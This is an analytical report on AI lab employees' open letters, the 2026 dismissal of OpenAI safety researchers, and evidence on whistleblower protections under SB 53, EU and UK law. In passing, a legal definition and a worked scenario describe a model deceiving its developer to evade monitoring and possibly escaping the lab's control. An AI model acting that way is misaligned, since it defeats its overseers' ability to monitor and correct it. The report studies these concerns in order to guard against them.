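The signers didn't ask any company to slow down at the time, though news reports often described the letter as a call to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said many signers he had talked to didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some signers even had doubts about pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought it might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

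Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed alongside staff, so this letter did not set staff against management. Nearly everyone seems to have signed by name. One OpenAI employee appears under his online pseudonym, roon, but he says the organizers chose it because they thought it was cooler.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count of signatures from the evening of July 28, with LinkedIn figures for the size of each company:

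| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The final number at OpenAI may have been a little higher. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published after their dismissal, claims that 394 OpenAI employees signed. That is plausible given the earlier count, and would be about 4% of the staff. Wang guessed that 8–10% of all frontier lab employees had signed, but the LinkedIn figures suggest 5% at most.

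Anthropic said it supported the employees' letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI. OpenAI said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta's chief scientist had signed the letter, but on the day it was released, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

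### A letter that threatened resignations

OpenAI's staff had put far more pressure on their employer in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days. But the signers had the ousted leaders' support and a promise of jobs at Microsoft, and many owned equity that might have lost much of its value if the company had collapsed. Safety staff who ask executives to delay a model may also have job offers, but they are unlikely to have the executives' support.

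| Letter | Signers | Names | Demand | Cost to the employer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, 2023 | More than 700 | Named | Altman's return | Directors lose their seats | Altman returned |
| A Right to Warn, 2024 | 13 | Six anonymous | Protection for critics | Less control over criticism and secrets | OpenAI pointed to existing channels |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | 1,386 | Nearly all named | US support for tools to pace AI | Little at first, perhaps a lot later | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

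### What does endorsement show?

Anthropic and OpenAI may simply have agreed with the letter. Anthropic had argued in research published in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development. Altman said on a podcast the day the letter came out that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Endorsing a letter signed by its own chief executive doesn't show how a company treats employees who disagree with him.

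The request also required very little of the companies, because it was addressed to the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by continuing, regardless of what the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone stopped. An executive in that position could sincerely want a common limit and still refuse to slow down alone.

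One critic, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, wrote, "They could just stop." Others suspected the big labs of wanting rules that would keep out competitors, though The Next Web points out that nobody has proved this motive.

As thezvi notes, the letter's drafters avoided words like "pause" and didn't spell out the full danger, so people could sign without agreeing on how serious it was. This presumably also made it easier for companies to endorse the letter.

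The number of signers probably mattered less. Anthropic had the highest share of signers and endorsed the letter, while Google had a much lower share and didn't. But employees will feel safer signing something their chief executive has signed, so the leaders' support may explain the signatures rather than the other way round. More than 600 Google employees signed the 2026 letter against a Pentagon deal, about three times the July count for "Pacing the Frontier", but Google conceded nothing on its military contracts.

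A lab would reveal more by accepting a request that its leaders agreed with but would find burdensome. Korbak and colleagues made such a request in the dismissed researchers' letter, writing that OpenAI and other labs shouldn't go ahead with anything that makes models harder to monitor. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, according to thezvi. But in the public note reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders agreed only that monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", and they didn't promise to hold back if a rival went ahead.

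### Did Jasmine Wang lose her job for signing?

OpenAI dismissed Wang after she signed, but that doesn't show it dismissed her because she signed. If 4% of OpenAI's staff signed and the company had dismissed three employees at random, the chance that at least one had signed would be about 11%. But safety researchers probably signed far more often than their colleagues. If half of them signed (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of three randomly chosen safety researchers had signed would be almost 88%.

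Wang's worries about AI could also have led her both to sign the letter and to do other things that annoyed her managers. In the two months between signing it and being dismissed, she posted about the dangers of automated AI research, opened an executive's email (by mistake, she says) and came under investigation over a leak. Any of these is a more obvious explanation for her dismissal than signing a letter that OpenAI had endorsed.

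Still, she may have been more than an ordinary signer, since Korbak and colleagues say she coined the term "pacing", which the petition then popularized. Employers have more reason to punish organizers than other signers, so the fact that the others kept their jobs doesn't rule out retaliation against her.

Yet even some of OpenAI's critics don't blame the petition. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* says that the leaking accusations against the three now seem false, but guesses that OpenAI was angry about the leak and fired people close to it. Wang wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". That description could cover signing a petition but doesn't single it out. Her case for a link would be stronger if, for example, investigators had asked her about her role in the letter.

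### What changed after the letters?

Most of the disruption around "A Right to Warn" came before the letter was published and so cannot have been a response to it. OpenAI had already disbanded its Superalignment team, whose two leaders had left, and according to VentureBeat it had announced a new Safety and Security Committee the week before. Most of the signers had no job at a lab to lose, and nobody outside OpenAI can check what happened to the four employees who signed anonymously.

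More changed after "Pacing the Frontier". Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that some employees urged top executives in September to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. But Isaac and Conger attribute the new mood mainly to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

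The letter may have helped by showing employees how many of their colleagues were worried. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who signed it, wrote that it created "common knowledge" of a possible need to coordinate. An employee who privately worries about the pace of AI may think she is alone until she sees 350 colleagues' names on a list that she knows her managers have seen too. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon, by resigning, had taken "the group chat public", which suggests that many people there already shared his concerns.

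The US government hasn't done much of what the signers asked. In September, President Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety (The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*). The code is for American companies and falls far short of an international effort to control the pace of AI.

There are no reports that either letter led a lab to close a team or reassign the signers as a group, though quieter ways of sidelining them probably wouldn't become public.

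### Does organized pressure cost safety staff their influence?

Astral Codex Ten argues that organizing would protect safety staff and give them more power, with or without a formal union. If a dozen top researchers threatened to leave, the company would want to negotiate regardless of the law, and firing dozens of them would be a public relations disaster. An organized group could also hold labs to their promises, for instance by demanding that they let in independent evaluators by a certain date. This might help honest executives, because people would trust their promises more if somebody inside the company could object when they broke one.

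Organizing might also help rival labs escape a prisoner's dilemma. Staff at OpenAI could refuse to build a model that is harder to monitor if staff at Anthropic refused too, so neither company would fall behind the other by holding back. Astral Codex Ten concedes that such a deal might be legally borderline and that other companies could still build the model.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that pressure works partly because companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He describes a draft federal bill, privately circulated by Anthropic, that would have made it very hard for the government to halt dangerous AI training. After fierce criticism online, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better, and the company said it would rewrite part of the bill. But it didn't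 offer to let states halt training, which Wiblin considers the most important issue. Outsiders seem to have applied much of this pressure, so the episode is only weak evidence of what employees can achieve.

The argument against organizing is that it could weaken a safety researcher's influence, which depends heavily on trust. Managers may tell her less if they expect her to take what she learns to an organized group of critics. When OpenAI's research leaders defended the October dismissals, they wrote that they "cannot do the work in front of us without a high degree of trust". Each public demand may also use up goodwill that she will need for a more serious warning later. Astral Codex Ten seems to acknowledge the problem when it suggests that employees who find the word "union" too adversarial could call themselves a research council.

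Working quietly with management isn't always safe either. Balesni lost his job even though, according to Korbak and colleagues, he had kept his managers informed about his proposal, which is most of what an advocate of working from the inside would recommend. Quiet warnings aren't always effective, as the two OpenAI employees who privately warned executives about poor monitoring found.

Neither side has much evidence, because no safety team at a frontier lab has publicly tested its power by threatening to resign together over a model. Safety staff could make such a threat more convincing by recruiting colleagues whose work the next model depends on. Astral Codex Ten suggests that many of these colleagues might join because they fear AI will take their jobs. It also warns that AI could start taking those jobs as soon as next year, after which a threat to resign would worry the company much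 less.

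## Do laws and internal channels reduce retaliation?

Employees report more wrongdoing when reporting does them less harm. Hardly any study measures whether whistleblower laws make employers retaliate less, so that effect is much less certain. Most rules that cover AI lab staff protect reports to a manager or a government body, so a researcher who tells an outside safety group about a lawful but dangerous project usually has little protection.

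### More reports or fewer reprisals?

Counting reprisals can make a law look harmful when it has made reporting safer. Suppose 100 employees see something dangerous, 30 report it and the employer punishes 10 of them. A new law then encourages 50 to report, and the employer punishes 12. Each reporter's risk has fallen from 33% to 24%, even though the employer punished two more people.

A law may also change who reports. If it encourages people with weaker evidence to report, employers may treat them differently from those who would have reported anyway. Congress strengthened the law protecting federal whistleblowers in 1994, yet employees identified as the source of a report perceived reprisals or threats about as often in 2010 as in 1992. This comparison can't show whether the law reduced retaliation, because nobody knows what the rate would have been without it.

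### When losing a job costs less

Some of the best evidence on reporting comes from changes in unemployment benefits, which governments don't set with whistleblowers in mind. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in these benefits in the United States. After an increase, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

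A seminar summary of the research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that complaints would increase by 36.9% if a law completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs. No real law does that, so the figure is an extrapolation. Benefits make dismissal less painful without making it less likely, so the study can't show whether employers retaliated less.

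Cutting unemployment benefits seems to discourage people from reporting. Gordon Dahl and Matthew Knepper studied sexual harassment charges after North Carolina halved its unemployment insurance. The charges became over 30% more "selective", meaning that a larger share had merit, which suggests that people with less certain cases kept quiet.

These results may not apply to AI labs. California's maximum unemployment benefit has long been $450 a week, or $11,700 over 26 weeks. That would make little difference to a researcher who stands to lose millions of dollars in unvested shares.

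### Do financial rewards help?

The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the US government and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied the effects of three appeals-court decisions that made such lawsuits more rewarding in some parts of the country. They compared changes in those areas with changes elsewhere over the same period, which helps rule out national trends as an explanation.

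Courts affected by the decisions received 6.9% more whistleblower lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and slightly more cases ended in a settlement, so the money doesn't seem to have attracted mainly worthless claims. Whistleblowers were no less likely to have reported the problem internally first.

The rewards compensated whistleblowers for retaliation but did not clearly prevent it. In their lawsuits, more than a third of employee whistleblowers said they had been fired, and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. These rates come from lawsuits, so they don't apply to everyone who reports. Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers' long-term income fell by about $6,500 a year, compared with an expected reward of about $140,000. But they measured income by the median in each whistleblower's neighborhood, so someone who took a large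 pay cut but didn't move would appear to have lost nothing.

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps 10–30%, as American financial regulators do. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty in SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, from $10 million to $1 million. A 30% share would therefore be at most $300,000, and a whistleblower who reported a lawful training run would receive nothing because there would be no penalty.

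### Can protection produce false reports?

In an experiment, researchers can observe both unreported misconduct and false reports. In *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018), participants played employers, employees and prosecutors for real money. The employer chose whether to break a rule, the employee chose whether to report it, and the prosecutor chose whether to investigate. The employer could then dismiss the employee, unless the employee had made a report and that version of the experiment protected those who did.

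| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees: true reports | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees: true reports | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees: false reports | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees: false reports | 14% | 38% |
| Prosecutors who investigated after a report | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct by employers of less productive employees | 38% | 39% |
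| Misconduct by employers of more productive employees | 42% | 56% |

The percentages for true reports are shares of employees whose employer broke the rule, and those for false reports are shares of employees whose employer didn't. Less productive employees had a strong reason to make false reports, because their employers almost always dismissed them otherwise. Suppose that 40% of employers break the rule and the two kinds of employee are equally common. Then 72% of reports are true without protection, but only 51% with it. Prosecutors investigated less, and employers didn't behave any better. (The rise from 42% to 56% wasn't statistically significant.)

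In the experiment, when the rules protected only employees whose reports an investigation had confirmed, false reports became much rarer and misconduct fell. But employees seldom know in advance whether investigators will confirm their suspicions, so such a law could deter honest people from reporting. Participants could also make a false report just by choosing an option, while a safety researcher would have to invent evidence that colleagues could check.

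The experiment found retaliation. When reporting was unprotected, employers dismissed 30% of the more productive employees who reported and 1% of those who didn't, even though they could expect a less productive replacement. The experiment couldn't test whether a law discourages retaliation, because in the version with protection employers could not dismiss anyone who reported.

### Do bigger penalties make employers behave better?

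From the 1970s, courts in most US states made an exception to employers' freedom to dismiss people without giving a reason. The exception bars dismissals that violate public policy, and it came to protect employees who claim compensation for an injury or report wrongdoing. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, compared states that adopted the exception at different times and found that it reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11–13%, starting the year after adoption.

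Laws passed by state legislatures had weaker and less consistent effects, except where they carried large penalties. An employee who sues under the courts' exception can win very large punitive damages. By contrast, an employer that breaks the anti-retaliation section of the main federal workplace safety law pays no fine.

Johnson and colleagues measured injuries rather than retaliation. Employers may have made workplaces safer because they could no longer silence complaints, or because injured employees claimed compensation more often. Either way, protections seem to matter more when violating them is expensive. The benefit was also larger among unionized employers, perhaps because unions help members use their rights.

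### What do internal hotlines achieve?

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies whose employees reported more had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. In an earlier draft, which they summarized in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the internal reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

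These are only associations. The companies with active systems were also more profitable, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and get sued less. The study doesn't show what happened to the people who reported. Still, it gives a reason not to treat a large number of internal reports as a bad sign, since staff at a lab that receives no reports may be afraid to make them.

Promising not to retaliate may not reassure employees. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which explicit assurances against retaliation had the opposite of the intended effect. One possible reason is that the assurances reminded employees of a danger they hadn't been considering.

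Anonymity has limits too, because a manager can often guess who reported a problem that only four people knew about. Mechtenberg and colleagues discuss a theoretical paper by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, who suggest making investigations reveal less about whether anyone complained. Suppose employees report 10 of every 100 training runs. If a lab investigates only those 10, managers can infer from every investigation that somebody complained. If it also investigates 18 of the other 90 at random, only 10 of the 28 investigations (36%) follow a complaint. The extra checks cost money, but they give the reporter some cover and might find problems nobody reported.

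### How often do complaints succeed?

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, also handles retaliation complaints under many other federal laws. It dismissed 56% of the 27,921 cases it decided from 2006 to 2016, according to figures cited by Mechtenberg and colleagues. The other 44% included settlements and withdrawals as well as wins for employees.

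Complaints succeeded even less often early in the pandemic. *OSHA Must Protect COVID Whistleblowers Who File Retaliation Complaints*, by the National Employment Law Project, a worker advocacy group, reports that OSHA dismissed more than half of 1,744 Covid-related complaints without investigating them. Khayyat (2020), in *Today's News & Commentary*, reports that by August 9, 2020, OSHA had opened investigations into about one in five and resolved 35, or 2%. Some of the others were still open after only a few months, so 2% isn't a final success rate. But a slow process is also a problem for an employee without a salary.

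### What must an employee prove?

The law can make it easier or harder to prove that an employee was punished for a report. Under a test American courts often use in employment cases, the employer only has to offer a legitimate reason for the punishment, and the employee must then prove that this reason is a pretext. Under many whistleblower laws, she instead has to show that the report was a contributing factor. The employer then has to prove, often by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report.

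The choice of test can decide a case, as it nearly did for Wallen Lawson, a sales manager at the paint company PPG. He alleged that his supervisor had told him to ruin slow-selling paint by tinting it the wrong color, so that PPG wouldn't have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this and later lost his job, which PPG blamed on poor performance. A federal judge ruled against Lawson because he hadn't shown that this reason was a pretext. As the California Workplace Law Blog noted, the California Supreme Court agreed to settle which test applied. In 2022 it chose the one easier for Lawson, without deciding whether PPG had retaliated.

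SB 53 uses the same approach for the safety staff it covers. Suppose a researcher shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, but the evidence suggests a 60% chance that the lab would have dismissed her anyway for mishandling a document. The lab would win under the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not", but it should lose under the clear-and-convincing standard. Courts don't express that standard as a percentage, but it requires much more certainty than 60%.

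American law often doesn't count marginalization as retaliation. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive is broader and lists poor appraisals, ostracism and forced medical referrals among the acts it forbids. It also requires courts to presume retaliation once an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm.

When a lab dismisses a researcher for breaching confidentiality, her legal protection depends on what she disclosed and whom she told. If the law covers both, the lab generally can't use the disclosure as grounds for dismissal. If she told someone the law doesn't cover, the lab can admit that it dismissed her for the disclosure and still win, so shifting the burden of proof won't help her. A 2016 federal law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

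### Would the law protect a report to a safety group?

Suppose a researcher at a large AI lab in California learns that the lab plans to train a model whose reasoning nobody will be able to monitor. No state or federal law forbids this, but she thinks the model could escape the lab's control, so she sends her analysis to a nonprofit that studies AI risk.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state commissioned, recommended whistleblower protections as a way to increase transparency. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It protects any employee who reports a violation of the law itself, but if a catastrophic risk breaks no law, it protects only "covered employees" who report it (Institute for Law & AI, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical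 safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). A safety researcher probably qualifies, but an engineer who discovers the same danger while fixing the lab's servers might not. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the definition as too narrow. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections.

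The danger has to be extreme. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A model's escape from its developer's control is one qualifying cause. The researcher also needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial.

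Even if she meets all these conditions, she sent her analysis to a recipient the law doesn't cover. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't mention safety groups. This omission could also affect the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, although any earlier warnings to their managers might qualify for protection.

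If the researcher had written to the attorney general instead, she could sue the lab for punishing her. A court could order the lab to stop retaliating, and the lab couldn't suspend that order just by appealing, according to FindLaw. This matters because an AI model may be obsolete before a lawsuit ends.

In the EU, the whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers current staff, former employees and contractors. It doesn't cover dangers that are lawful, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A training run that is legal in California might therefore breach European rules if the lab plans to sell the model in the EU. A researcher who reasonably believed this would be protected if she told the authorities. She could also go public if she reasonably believed there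 was an imminent danger to the public, but a private message to a nonprofit probably doesn't count as going public. It is unclear how much the directive would help someone who works in San Francisco.

British law might treat her better, which matters for Google DeepMind's staff in London. The Public Interest Disclosure Act covers disclosures about likely dangers to health or safety even when nobody has broken a law. It can protect a disclosure to an outside group if, for example, the employee has already told her employer, isn't acting for personal gain and behaves reasonably. A tribunal would probably ask why she chose a nonprofit over a regulator.

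The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers across the United States. It would cover reports of a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger isn't illegal. Employees would complain to the Labor Department, OSHA's parent agency, and could go to court if it took too long. But the bill would protect only reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, so it wouldn't help the researcher either. It was still a proposal in late 2026 and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027.

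| Rule | Covers a lawful danger? | Covers a private report to a safety group? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if catastrophic and reported by a covered employee | No |
| EU directive | Only if she reasonably believes it breaches EU rules | Probably not |
| UK disclosure law | Yes | Sometimes |
| Proposed US act | Yes, if substantial and specific | No |

Lawmakers have a reason not to protect reports to safety groups. Any organization can call itself one, and a lab can't easily check whether it keeps secrets. But some of these groups can judge a technical claim about a model much better than a state attorney general's office can. A law could address both problems by protecting confidential reports to evaluators on an approved list.

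### What have labs promised their staff?

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report problems internally and to tell employees about their rights each year. The company must send monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). These requirements should make it harder for a manager to keep a warning from the directors, but the directors may agree with the manager that it needs no action.

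Some labs made promises before the law required them to. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the controversy over its exit agreements. The policy bans retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. It also said it wouldn't use non-disparagement agreements in a way that discouraged people from publicly raising safety concerns.

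Outsiders can't easily compare these policies because companies have often kept them private. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, assessed seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing a policy is a minimal standard, and OpenAI also has the most publicly disputed dismissals of any lab. Employees would learn more if labs published how many reports they received, how long they took to answer them, and how many of the people who reported still had the same job, computing quota and model access a year later.
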